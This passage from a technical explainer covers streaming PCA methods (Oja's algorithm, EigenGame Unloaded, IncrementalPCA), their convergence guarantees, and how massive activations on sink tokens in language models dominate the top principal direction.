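The original EigenGame also works poorly with small batches. Each penalty contains a ratio of two quantities estimated from the same batch, and averaging these ratios over many batches does not give the ratio for the full data. *EigenGame Unloaded* (Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) removes this bias by changing the update for direction i to Cv̂ᵢ − Σⱼ (v̂ᵢᵀCv̂ⱼ)v̂ⱼ, summed over j < i. Each term now contains the covariance matrix only once, so averaging the updates from several devices gives the same result as one large batch.

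They tested the new version on about 14 billion embeddings of width 2,560 from Meena, a Google language model. At this width they could also accumulate the exact covariance matrix for comparison, which took 1.5 days on one machine. With 32 TPUs, the new version recovered the top 256 eigenvectors in order in 2 hours 45 minutes, after processing roughly half the data. The original version did not benefit from more TPUs. This test is much stronger evidence than the ResNet-200 checks because it compared individual directions with the exact ones. However, the standard was lenient, since an estimate could count as correct at up to 22.5 degrees from the true direction, a sin-squared error of 0.15.

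### Subtracting the mean in one pass

All these methods estimate the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix unless the activations are centred. The true mean is unknown until the stream ends, so one solution is to subtract a running mean. After n activations with mean μₙ, the next activation x changes the mean to μₙ + (x − μₙ)/(n + 1), and the update then uses x minus the new mean. Storing the running mean takes only d extra numbers.

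Early in the stream, the running mean is inaccurate. Subtracting a vector a instead of the true mean μ adds (μ − a)(μ − a)ᵀ to the covariance matrix. After n independent activations, the size of this extra term is about the total variance divided by n. If the top direction holds 10% of the variance, the term falls to 1% of the top eigenvalue after 1,000 activations. It falls more slowly for neighbouring tokens, which are correlated. Using the first few thousand tokens only to estimate the mean avoids most of the problem.

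With the noisy power method, a program can instead subtract m(mᵀV̂) from S at the end of each block, where m is the block's mean. This centres the block exactly but discards any variance between blocks. If each block comes from a different document, it removes the differences in mean activation that distinguish the documents.

Another solution needs no estimate of the mean. If x and x′ are independent activations, the mean cancels in their difference, and (x − x′)/√2 has mean zero and covariance matrix C. A program can feed these scaled differences to any of the methods, but it gets only one update from every two activations. The pairs should come from different passages, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a language, and their difference cancels these along with the mean.

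### Processing tokens in batches on a GPU

GPUs are inefficient at handling one token at a time, so in practice programs stack B activations as the rows of a matrix X and compute Xᵀ(XV̂)/B. For 512 tokens of width 4,096 and 64 directions, computing XV̂ first takes about 0.5 billion operations in total, whereas computing XᵀX first takes 17 billion and builds the matrix that the method is meant to avoid. Oja's algorithm then adds η times the result to V̂ and orthonormalises once. Because every token's projection uses the old V̂, this differs from making 512 separate updates, but only slightly when the steps are small.

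With several GPUs, each can compute this product for its own tokens and share only a d × k matrix. The activations can be 16-bit, but the running totals and V̂ should be at least 32-bit, for the same reasons as with the exact matrix.

*OjaKV* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Oja's algorithm inside a running language model. Attention modules store two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory in long texts. OjaKV stores most of these vectors as coordinates in a smaller subspace. It updates the subspace thoroughly when the model processes the prompt, then lightly at intervals as the model generates text. A typical key has only 128 entries, so its covariance matrix would be tiny. Oja's algorithm is useful here instead because it updates the subspace with little computation, without a new SVD of the whole history.

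### Incremental PCA in scikit-learn

Many researchers will first meet streaming PCA as IncrementalPCA, a class in the Python library scikit-learn. It keeps the mean, the top k directions and their singular values, and the number of samples seen. Kastner and Patrini, in *_incremental_pca.py*, implement each update after the first as follows:

1. Subtract the new batch's own mean from it.
2. Stack the old directions, each multiplied by its singular value, on top of the centred batch.
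3. Add one more row, proportional to the difference between the old mean and the batch's mean.
4. Compute an SVD of the stacked matrix and keep the top k directions and singular values.

The extra row restores the between-batch variance that centring each batch separately removes. If the class discarded nothing in the last step, the result would match ordinary PCA on all the data so far, apart from rounding.

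Unlike Oja's algorithm, IncrementalPCA has no step size. Its errors come from discarding directions after every batch, and they can be permanent. Suppose it keeps one direction. Each batch contributes 10 units of squared variation along a direction of its own, perhaps the topic of one document, and 6 units along a direction that all the batches share. IncrementalPCA discards the shared direction after every batch because 6 is less than 10. After ten batches, the data contain 60 units along the shared direction, but IncrementalPCA still returns a direction with 10. Oja's algorithm with small steps would find the shared direction because it averages over many batches. IncrementalPCA would also find it here if it kept two directions, so it is wise to keep more directions than the analysis needs.

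The default settings work poorly for wide activations. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.IncrementalPCA*, memory use is on the order of the batch size times the width, and the default batch size is five times the width. At width 4,096, one batch takes 336 MB in 32-bit numbers, five times as much as the exact covariance matrix. A smaller batch solves this, but it must contain at least k samples. The SVDs can also be slow, as in the compression method Dobi-SVD. The Python library TorchDR has a GPU version that needs to hold only the current batch in GPU memory.

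### Comparing the methods

In the table, B is the number of tokens in a batch or block. Memory is measured in stored numbers and includes the batch only if the method has to copy it or keep it for reuse.

| Method | Memory | Operations per token | Settings to choose | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oja's algorithm | dk, or 2dk in batches | 4dk, plus order dk²/B for QR | Step sizes, batch size | Ordered directions |
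| Noisy power method | 2dp | 4dp, plus order dp²/B for QR | Block size, number of columns p | Subspace; ordered directions after a final rotation |
| History PCA | 2dk, or (B + 2k)d with repeated multiplication | About 4dk for each multiplication, plus QR | Block size, multiplications per block | Ordered directions and eigenvalues |
| EigenGame | 2dk, divisible between devices | 4dk, plus order k² for penalties | Step sizes, batch size | Ordered directions |
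| IncrementalPCA | About (B + k)d, or 5d² by default | Order d(B + k)²/B for small batches, d² for large ones | Batch size, number of directions kept | Ordered directions and variances |

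## What do the convergence theorems promise for independent, well-behaved data?

For independent activations without extreme values, Oja's algorithm needs about as many samples as exact PCA to guarantee a given accuracy. After n activations, the squared sine of the angle between its estimate and the true top direction is at most a constant times V/(gap² n), where V measures how noisy single activations are and the gap is the difference between the top two covariance eigenvalues. The guarantee requires step sizes suited to the gap, which is usually unknown. When the gap is very small, no method can identify the top direction from a realistic amount of data, but a streaming method can still find a direction with nearly as much variance.

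### What the theorems assume

Jain and colleagues start from independent random matrices A₁, …, Aₙ that all have the same expected value. For centred activations, Aᵢ is xᵢxᵢᵀ and the expected value is the covariance matrix C. For batches, Aᵢ is the average of xxᵀ over the batch. They make three further assumptions, in which the norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector:

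- ‖Aᵢ − C‖ never exceeds a fixed number M.
- The expected value of (Aᵢ − C)² has norm at most V.
- The eigengap λ₁ − λ₂ is positive.

The number M (unrelated to the second-moment matrix, which has the same letter) is roughly the largest squared length that any single activation can have. V is an average, so it depends much less on rare activations. For normally distributed activations, Xu and Li (2026) calculate in *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Streaming r-PCA* that V equals λ₁² plus λ₁ times the total variance. Normal data has no finite M, because its vectors can be arbitrarily long, so the theorem of Jain and colleagues does not strictly apply even to normal data.

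For example, normally distributed activations with d = 822 might have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 10, 8 and 820 copies of 0.1. The total variance is 10 + 8 + 82 = 100, so V = 100 + 1,000 = 1,100. The gap is 2, so V/gap² = 275.

### The error bound and its step sizes

Jain and colleagues use the step size ηᵢ = 6/(gap × (β + i)) for activation number i, where

β = 720 × max(M/gap, (V + λ₁²)/gap²).

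If n is greater than β^1.2 × d^0.1, then with probability above 3/4 the sin-squared error is at most a constant times

V/(gap² n) + 1/n².

The number β sets the length of a burn-in period. The steps are nearly constant while i is much smaller than β, and afterwards they shrink in proportion to 1/i. A large β also keeps the first steps small, so that no single activation can move the estimate far.

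With the constant set to one, the bound for the example is about 275/n, which would fall to 0.01 after 27,500 activations. But β is 216,000 in the example, so the theorem applies only after 4.9 million activations, when 275/n is already below 0.0001. M would matter only if it exceeded 600, and squared lengths that large almost never occur here. A variant with larger steps, proportional to log d, gives a useful bound from about 1.1 million activations, but its main term is larger by a factor of log d, about 6.7. These thresholds come from loose constants in the proof, so they are a poor guide to how many activations the algorithm needs in practice.

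The corresponding bound for the top eigenvector of the exact sample covariance matrix, with failure probability δ, is

16 V log(d/δ)/(gap² n) + (4M log(d/δ)/gap)²/n².

The proof for exact PCA uses the matrix Bernstein inequality to bound how far the average of n independent random matrices can be from its expected value. Wedin's theorem, a relative of the Davis–Kahan theorem, then divides that error by the gap. The main term contains V/(gap² n), as it does for Oja's algorithm, but with an additional log d. This extra factor comes from the matrix Bernstein inequality and does not show that Oja's algorithm is more accurate than exact PCA, because both formulas are only upper bounds.

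One disadvantage of streaming appears in β, which contains λ₁² as well as V. If every Aᵢ were exactly C, there would be no noise, so V would be zero and exact PCA would need only one sample. Oja's algorithm would still need many updates to turn a random starting vector towards the top eigenvector.

The noisy power method has a weaker guarantee. When Jain and colleagues adapted an existing bound for it to their assumptions, the result was larger than their own bound by a factor of λ₁/gap and additional logarithmic factors. λ₁/gap is 5 in the example, and it would be 50 if the second eigenvalue were 9.8. The analysis covers the case where the noise in every block pushes the estimate in the same direction. Noise from independent blocks partly cancels, so the method probably does better than its bound.

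### Why the proof works

Rescaling w after each update changes only its length, so for the analysis the rescaling can wait until the end. Oja's algorithm then multiplies the random starting vector w₀ by the matrix

Bₙ = (I + ηₙAₙ) ⋯ (I + η₁A₁)

and rescales the result once. This is a single step of the power method, applied to Bₙ instead of C.

An unlucky early activation could leave w perpendicular to the top direction, and w would then stay perpendicular even if every later sample equalled C. Jain and colleagues therefore study Bₙ instead of following w from one update to the next. With small enough steps, every factor in Bₙ is invertible, so Bₙ cannot erase the top direction completely.

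A single power step succeeds if Bₙ amplifies the top direction much more than all the others combined. If the step sizes sum to S, then without noise the squared component along the top direction would grow by a factor of about exp(2λ₁S), and each squared component along the others by at most about exp(2λ₂S). There are d − 1 other directions, so their combined size relative to the top one would be at most about d × exp(−2 × gap × S).

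Noise adds a second term. Update i transfers at most ηᵢ²V of the top direction's growth to the other directions. Later updates shrink this contribution by a factor of exp(−2 × gap × the sum of the later step sizes).

Now let the step size be α/(gap × (β + i)), where α = 6 in the theorem above. S is then about (α/gap) × log(n/β), and the two terms become

d(β/n)^(2α) + α²/(2α − 1) × V/(gap² n).

With α = 6, the first term falls as 1/n¹², so noise soon accounts for almost all the error. The factor α²/(2α − 1) is 3.3 at α = 6, and its minimum is 1, at α = 1.

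These terms are averages over possible data, so a particular stream could differ from them. For the unwanted directions, Jain and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean. For the top direction, they show that growth varies little from stream to stream. This result requires (V + λ₁²) times the sum of the squared step sizes to be small, which is why V + λ₁² appears in β.

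### Raising the success probability

The guarantee allows a failure probability of 1/4. To reduce this, Jain and colleagues suggest running several copies of the algorithm and taking the geometric median of the results, the point with the smallest total distance to them. The number of copies needed grows only as log(1/δ), where δ is the acceptable failure probability.

Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar give a simple version that also works for subspaces. For each result, it finds the smallest radius around that result that contains more than half of all the results, then returns the result with the smallest radius. Suppose more than half of the results lie within a distance r of the truth. Any two of these are within 2r of each other, so the smallest radius is at most 2r. The ball around the chosen result also contains more than half of the results, so at least one result in it is within r of the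 truth. The chosen result is therefore within 2r + r = 3r of the truth, and its squared error is at most 9r².

The proof needs 24 log(1/δ) copies, or 111 for a 99% success rate. The copies must be independent, so each needs its own part of the stream. With 1/111 of the data per copy and a ninefold increase in squared error, the guaranteed squared error is about 1,000 times that of a single run on the whole stream. The method is therefore more useful for finding a reliable starting point than for producing the final estimate.

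### More than one direction

For k directions, the relevant gap is λₖ − λₖ₊₁. The overlap between the k current directions and the k true ones is a k × k matrix, and the error depends on its inverse. When k = 1, the overlap is a single number, which the proof can bound separately. For larger k, a random start can make the inverse very large. One earlier guarantee therefore required a starting point so accurate that the probability of a random start meeting the requirement falls exponentially in d.

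Allen-Zhu and Li (2016), in *First Efficient Convergence for Streaming k-PCA*, proved the first guarantee for k directions that starts from random directions and needs a sample size that depends only logarithmically on d. They assume that no activation is longer than 1. Up to logarithms, the algorithm first needs a warm-up of order k(λ₁ + … + λₖ)/gap² activations, after which the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles is about

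(λ₁ + … + λₖ)/(gap² n).

For activations of length up to R, this becomes R²(λ₁ + … + λₖ)/(gap² n). The typical squared length in the example is 100. Using that for R² with k = 1 gives 250/n, close to the 275/n above.

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that no method, even one that stores all the data, can guarantee an expected error below order kλₖ/(gap² n) for every distribution. Their rate is therefore nearly the best possible when the top k eigenvalues are similar in size. Their variant Oja++ shortens the warm-up by a factor of about k. It starts with k/2 random directions and adds k/4, k/8 and so on in later stages, because a smaller set of random directions is less likely to have a large inverse overlap.

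Their proof requires each update to use a single activation because it relies on a formula for a matrix's inverse after a rank-one change, but GPU programs usually average over a batch. *Streaming k-PCA* (Huang, Niles-Weed and Ward, 2021) extends the guarantee to updates of any rank. After a burn-in of order kM²/(δ²gap²), the sine of the largest angle is at most of order (M/gap) × √(1/n), up to logarithmic factors, where n counts the updates after the burn-in. Their M bounds the deviation in a slightly larger norm.

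This bound has a wider scope but is weaker, because it depends on M² instead of the V in Jain and colleagues' bound. For single activations in the example, M is at least about 100, so M²/gap² is at least about 2,500 instead of 275. Averaging over a batch reduces the typical deviation much more than the worst possible deviation.

Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar extend the one-direction argument to k directions by representing each k-dimensional subspace as a single vector in a much larger space, with one coordinate for every choice of k axes out of d. Finding the top k directions is then equivalent to finding one top direction, whose eigenvalue is λ₁ + … + λₖ. The second-largest eigenvalue has λₖ₊₁ in place of λₖ, so the gap is still λₖ − λₖ₊₁. The factor d in the start-up term becomes the number of ways to choose k axes out of d. With d = 4,096 and k = 64, the logarithm of this factor is about 327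 instead of 8.3, so the bound requires a much longer start-up. This is probably longer than necessary, because the sum of 64 squared sines cannot exceed 64.

### Why only the interaction between top and tail directions matters

V includes noise that cannot change the direction of the estimate w. Let y be the coordinate of an activation x along the top direction, and let zⱼ be its coordinate along any other principal direction j. When w is close to the top direction, xᵀw is close to y, so Oja's algorithm adds about ηyx to w. The part of this update along the top direction, ηy², only lengthens w, and rescaling removes it. The part along direction j, ηyzⱼ, turns w. Products of the form zᵢzⱼ have little effect because they only multiply errors in w that are already small.

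The same products determine the error of exact PCA. In a sample of n activations, the estimated covariance between the top direction and direction j is the average of yzⱼ. Its expected value is zero, and for normal data its variance is λ₁λⱼ/n. To a first approximation, the estimated top direction tilts towards direction j by this covariance divided by λ₁ − λⱼ. Squaring the tilts and adding them up gives an expected sin-squared error of

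(1/n) × Σ λ₁λⱼ/(λ₁ − λⱼ)², summed over j ≥ 2.

For k directions, the sum runs over every pair of a top direction i and a tail direction j. Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar note that this equals the large-sample error of maximum likelihood estimation for normal data, which is the lowest error achievable in general.

In the example, the second direction contributes 80/4 = 20. Each of the other 820 directions contributes 1/9.9², or about 0.0102, and together they contribute about 8.4. The error is therefore about 28/n, a tenth of the generic 275/n. The table repeats the calculation with the second eigenvalue raised to 9.8. Each entry is the coefficient of 1/n, with unknown constants and logarithms set to one.

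| | Second eigenvalue 8 | Second eigenvalue 9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic bound, V/gap² | 275 | 27,950 |
| Xu and Li's bound | 225 | 22,950 |
| First-order error, top direction | 28 | 2,458 |
| Part of it towards the second direction | 20 | 2,450 |
| Part of it towards the other 820 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| First-order error, plane of the top two | 19 | 17 |

When the second eigenvalue rises to 9.8, the top direction becomes almost 90 times harder to estimate, and nearly all the additional error arises because the estimate tilts toward the second direction. The plane containing both directions becomes slightly easier to estimate, because both of its eigenvalues are now far above 0.1.

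Xu and Li prove a bound for k directions that leaves out the noise within the top subspace. They assume a random start and sub-Gaussian data, meaning data with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, up to scale. For one direction, their bound on the squared error is λ₁(λ₂ + … + λ_d)/(gap² n), apart from constants and logarithms. This bound lowers the figure in the table only from 275 to 225, because it still applies the smallest gap to every tail direction. The first-order formula lowers it to 28 by using each direction's own gap.

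Xu and Li's bound improves much more on the generic one when the top direction dominates. If that direction holds 99% of the variance and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over 100 others, the generic bound is 2.0/n and theirs is 0.01/n. If the top k directions hold all the variance, the noise floor of order 1/n disappears and the error shrinks geometrically towards zero.

They also show that their rate is nearly tight for Oja's algorithm. If the gap is comparable to λ₁ and the top and tail coordinates are independent of each other, then with probability at least about 1/12 the sine error reaches the order of the upper bound divided by √(log n). The same analysis supports a bootstrap method for putting error bars on the estimate.

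### The best step size depends on the unknown gap

All the step sizes so far depend on the gap, the difference between two eigenvalues that a researcher would normally learn from PCA itself. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the right step sizes are given, and leave open how to choose them from data. Xu and Li use a constant step proportional to log n/(gap × n), which also requires knowing n, the length of the stream.

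The formula with α shows how a wrong guess at the gap worsens the error bound. If a researcher uses steps of 1/(g × (β + i)), where g is the guess, then α is the true gap divided by g. A correct guess gives α = 1 and the smallest noise term.

If the guess is ten times too small, the steps are ten times too large and α = 10. The error still falls as 1/n, but the noise term grows by a factor of 100/19, or about 5, and the burn-in needed for the guarantee becomes 100 times longer.

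Overestimating the gap is worse. If the guess g is more than twice the true gap, α is below 1/2, and the starting error fades more slowly than 1/n. Tuning the step sizes for a second eigenvalue of 8 when it is actually 9.8 overestimates the gap tenfold, so α = 0.1. The error then falls only as n^(−0.2), and halving it takes 32 times as much data. The algorithm still converges in theory, but in practice the estimate would seem to stop improving before it was accurate.

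For a single layer, a researcher can estimate the gap from the exact covariance matrix of a small sample, but this works poorly when the gap is small. With 5,000 independent, normally distributed activations, the estimate of an eigenvalue of 10 has a standard error of about 0.2, which is as large as the gap between eigenvalues of 10 and 9.8.

### Averaging without knowing the gap

Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar avoid the need for the gap by averaging many estimates from the same run. Their method has two phases:

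1. Divide the first half of the stream into blocks and run Oja's algorithm on each from a random start, with a constant step proportional to n^(−α). Choose one result by the majority method described above.
2. Starting from this result, process the second half with the step size t^(−α) for activation number t, and average the estimates along the way.

Here α is a fixed exponent between 1/2 and 1, with a different role from the earlier α. The simulations use α = 2/3. Before adding each estimate to the average, the program rotates the estimate's k directions to match the current average as closely as possible, because many different sets of directions can span the same subspace.

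Steps of t^(−2/3) shrink more slowly than 1/t, so their sum grows quickly enough to remove the starting error for any positive gap, given enough data. The larger steps also make each estimate noisier, so its squared error falls only as n^(−2/3). Most of this noise is fluctuation around the true subspace, which averaging the estimates largely cancels.

The main term in their error bound is the previous section's sum over pairs, with each pair's own gap, multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor that depends on the chance of failure. The average thus reaches the best possible 1/n rate without using the gap. Because the average includes only the second half of the stream, the error in the example would be roughly 57/n instead of 28/n, even if the constants were one.

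The other drawbacks worsen quickly as the gap shrinks. With α = 2/3, the error bound has additional terms that fall as n^(−4/3), and at least one has a coefficient that grows as 1/gap⁴. These terms eventually become negligible, but with a small gap that can take a very long stream. The theorem also requires n to exceed a quantity proportional to 1/gap³, whereas the sample size for a well-tuned Oja's algorithm grows as 1/gap². If the activations in the example are scaled to a total variance of 1, the gap is 0.02. For a 10% chance of failure, the condition on n then requires nearly a trillion activations, even with its constant set to one.

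The scale of the activations matters because the step sizes are fixed in advance, while each update grows with the square of the activation's length. Scaling the activations up relaxes the condition on the gap but tightens the conditions that prevent overly large steps. The method doesn't require the user to set the gap, but rescaling the data still changes the effective step size.

In simulations, Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar tested the method on heavy-tailed data scaled to unit length. In four settings with 20 or 30 dimensions, the error fell in proportion to 1/n once the number of samples, n, reached 1,600, while the theorem's condition would have required tens or hundreds of millions. However, the gaps in these tests were between 20% and 46% of the total variance, so the tests provide little evidence about small gaps, where tuning the steps is hardest and a method that doesn't need the gap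 would be most useful.

### What can be promised when the gap is negligible

When λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, there is no single top direction to find. The theorems then guarantee only that the estimate has little overlap with directions of clearly lower variance and that the variance along the estimate is close to λ₁.

Gu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Gap-Free Streaming PCA Beyond Rank-One Updates*, prove both for the top direction. For the first, they choose a tolerance γ and measure the squared overlap of the estimate with all directions whose eigenvalues are below (1 − γ)λ₁. Up to logarithms, Oja's algorithm brings this overlap below Δ with

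V/(λ₁²γ²Δ) + 1/γ

activations. In the example with eigenvalues 10 and 9.8, setting γ = 0.9 counts only the 820 directions with eigenvalue 0.1. With constants and logarithms set to one, an overlap below 0.01 takes about 1,400 activations. The generic bound for separating the top direction from the second to the same accuracy requires 2.8 million.

For the second guarantee, the variance along the estimate is at least (1 − α)λ₁ after about

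V/(λ₁²α²) + 1/α

activations, where α is now the acceptable loss. A loss of at most 5% takes about 4,500 activations in the same example. Jain and colleagues had left open how to prove a good guarantee of this kind, since converting a bound on overlap directly gives a sample size that grows as 1/α³. Gu and colleagues instead bound the overlap at every tolerance at once and add up the losses. They also prove lower bounds that nearly match the main terms of both guarantees.

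The 1/α² rate comes from the worst case, in which the gap between the first two eigenvalues is about λ₁/√n, where n is the number of activations. This gap is small enough that the algorithm can still mix up the two directions, but large enough that doing so loses about 1/√n of the variance. Keeping this share below α requires about 1/α² activations. The loss is smaller when the gap is tiny, because the two directions capture nearly equal variance, and when it is large, because the algorithm soon separates them.

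Gu and colleagues require V to be finite but don't require a limit M on single activations, so their result covers normally distributed data. Their proof compares the random product Bₙ with its expected value, which is the same product with every Aᵢ replaced by C. The expected product is easy to analyse because it contains no noise. They show that the squared relative difference between the two products is, on average, at most about V times the sum of the squared steps. With n equal steps, separating directions at tolerance γ requires steps of about (log d)/(γλ₁n), which makes this bound about V log²d/(γ²λ₁²n). Requiring the bound to be below Δ gives the sample size above, up to logarithmic factors.

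Without a limit on individual activations, the basic guarantee holds only with constant probability. Running several copies of the algorithm and choosing the result closest to most of the others doesn't help, because correct results may be perpendicular to one another. Gu and colleagues start every copy from the same set of random vectors and combine the copies' unnormalised products before extracting a direction. These products all approximate the same matrix, so they should agree even when the top eigenvalues are equal.

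For k directions, Allen-Zhu and Li give comparable guarantees for updates that use one activation at a time. One guarantee is that the variance along the i-th estimated direction is at least λᵢ minus a tolerance ρ after about k/ρ² activations of length at most 1. No one has yet proved a nearly optimal result that covers k directions, batches and a negligible gap together.

| Guarantee | Directions | Covers batches | Requires a positive gap | Assumption about the data |
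|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1 | Yes | Yes | Limits M and V |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | k | No | No | Limited length |
| Huang and colleagues | k | Yes | Yes | Limited deviation |
| Xu and Li | k | No | Yes | Sub-Gaussian |
| Pham, Rinaldo and Sarkar, with averaging | k | No | Yes, but its size can be unknown | Limited deviation |
| Gu and colleagues | 1 | Yes | No | Finite V |

According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the gap is usually small in practice. A small gap is almost inevitable when eigenvalues decline gradually and k is large. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 has eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a researcher wants the top 64 directions. The gap between 1/64 and 1/65 is 0.00024. If R² equals the total variance, 8.9, Allen-Zhu and Li's bound for a known gap is about 730 million/n. The sum over pairs is only about 29,000/n, because most pairs of top and tail directions have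 eigenvalues much further apart than 1/64 and 1/65.

With 46,000 independent, normally distributed activations, exact PCA would therefore reduce the average squared sine of the 64 principal angles to about 0.01. The estimated subspace would capture only 0.15% less variance than the best 64 directions.

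## What do a few tokens with enormous activations do to the estimate?

In most language models, a few tokens have activations hundreds of times longer than the rest, and these all point in nearly the same direction. That direction becomes the top principal direction, and Oja's algorithm typically finds it after one or two such tokens. The convergence bounds for later directions are too large to be useful, but the algorithm can still find those directions if the enormous activations are closely enough aligned.

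### Where massive activations occur

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single coordinate of the residual stream whose value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. The tokens that carry such values draw much of the model's attention, so researchers call them sink tokens. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, removed this concentration of attention in Llama 3 8B by clamping just three coordinates.

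| Model | Coordinates | Largest value | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415 and 2533 | 2,622 | 0.2 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100 and 4743 | 1,264 | 0.4 | First token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | 7,100 | 0.3 | First token, punctuation, some words such as "and" and "of" |

The coordinates are the same for every text, but they depend on the random seed used in training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia 410M, a small open model, trained from different seeds. No two copies shared any of their three largest coordinates.

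The model needs these values, but they act as constants and carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their averages in Llama 2 7B, accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests stayed at 69%. Setting them to zero cut it to 37%.

Nearly any token becomes a sink in first position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried every vocabulary item there in seven models, and over 98% produced massive activations in each. They also located the modules that add the huge values and those that later cancel them:

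| Model | Number of layers | Values appear in layer | Values cancel in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Anyone who runs PCA on a middle layer of these models will therefore encounter them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) examined other models and found none in OLMo 2 7B. In Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models, they appeared only when the text began with the special start-of-text token, so a single tokeniser setting can determine the top principal direction. In Gemma 3, the values grow from layer to layer and can exceed the largest number fp16 can represent. In Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models, massive activations also appear on ordinary words such as "polished"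 and "cold".

PCA depends on the length of the whole activation, which is less extreme than its largest coordinate. If the two largest values in Llama 2 7B belong to the same sink token, that token's length is about 3,000. An ordinary token with normally distributed coordinates and a median magnitude of 0.2 has a length of about 19. The sink token is then about 160 times longer, although its largest coordinate is 13,000 times the median magnitude.

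### How a token becomes so long

The MLPs in Llama and similar models compute two linear functions of their input, apply SiLU to one of them, and multiply the two results coordinate by coordinate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so doubling a large input can quadruple the output.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, each massive coordinate is roughly a constant times the squared projection of the MLP's input onto one trigger direction. The massive coordinates all share this direction, so they rise together in fixed proportions. The first token matches the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself, so each attention module applies the same linear map to it in every text.

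Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute this account's assumption that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for sink tokens. This was roughly true in only one of the six models they tested. They instead trace the trigger to a single input coordinate, which is number 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. For the first token of one sample text, that coordinate had a value of 8.8, while all the others were below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the MLP random numbers, moving the largest number to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

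On either account, the MLP adds a vector with almost the same direction, but varying length, to every token that triggers it. Mao and colleagues calculate that, as coordinate 894 grows, the output's direction approaches a limit within about 0.3 degrees of one column of the MLP's output matrix. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's direction stayed nearly the same across inputs and through the layers after layer 7, where the massive activations form.

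Some model designs avoid most of the problem. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and the standard design produced a largest value of 3,818. Normalising each module's output as well as its input reduced this to 520. Gated attention, which multiplies the attention module's output by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token, reduced it from 3,818 to about 200 with no loss in perplexity. A gate lets an attention head contribute nothing, so the head no longer needs a sink token for unwanted attention. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Next already uses gated attention.

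If ordinary tokens in these models have the length of 19 estimated above, a single coordinate of 3,818 in a text of 1,024 tokens would account for 97.5% of the second moment (the sum of all squared lengths), and a coordinate of 202 would account for 10%.

### Why one long token determines the top direction

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove how much of the second moment the top direction must hold when one token is very long. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the activations of one text. Let S be the squared length of the first token, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and θᵢ the angle between token i and the first token. The alignment of the other tokens with the first is

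a = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, summed over every token except the first,

which lies between 0 and 1. The theorem states that the largest singular value of X satisfies

σ₁² ≥ S + aR.

The bound holds because σ₁² is the maximum of ‖Xu‖² over unit vectors u. If u points along the first token, the first row contributes S and every other row contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, for a total of S + aR. Therefore σ₁² is at least S + aR.

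The squared singular values add up to S + R, so the top direction holds at least (S + aR)/(S + R) of the second moment. In a text of 1,024 tokens where the first token's activation has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, S = 1,000,000 and R = 1,023, so the top direction holds 99.9% even with no alignment. It lies within 0.12 degrees of the first token's direction, by the bound of Yu, Wang and Samworth.

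Subtracting the mean barely changes this. The mean contains only 1/1,024 of the sink token, so centring shortens that token from 1,000 to about 999, and the share remains 99.9%. More generally, suppose a fraction ε of tokens equal a sink vector s and the rest have mean m. The sinks add εssᵀ to the second-moment matrix and ε(1 − ε)(s − m)(s − m)ᵀ to the covariance matrix, where 1 − ε is almost 1 when sinks are rare.

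The ratio varies in real models. For Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the first token's activation vector as about 100 times longer than the others in one place and 1,000 times longer in another. A ratio of 100 would give a share of at least 91% in the same example.

They tested the theorem's predictions in six models on 7,500 maths problems. They measured how concentrated the activations were with the entropy −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of the second moment in direction j. The entropy is zero when one direction holds the entire second moment. It fell in the same layers where the first token's activation grew, and the layer-to-layer changes in the two had a correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the theorem's bounds almost equalled the measured values.

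An ablation shows that the long token causes the concentration. In Llama 3 8B, removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token kept that token within twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the first token grows in several stages, and removing one stage undid only part of the effect. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises because the first token is long from the start and the other tokens shrink.

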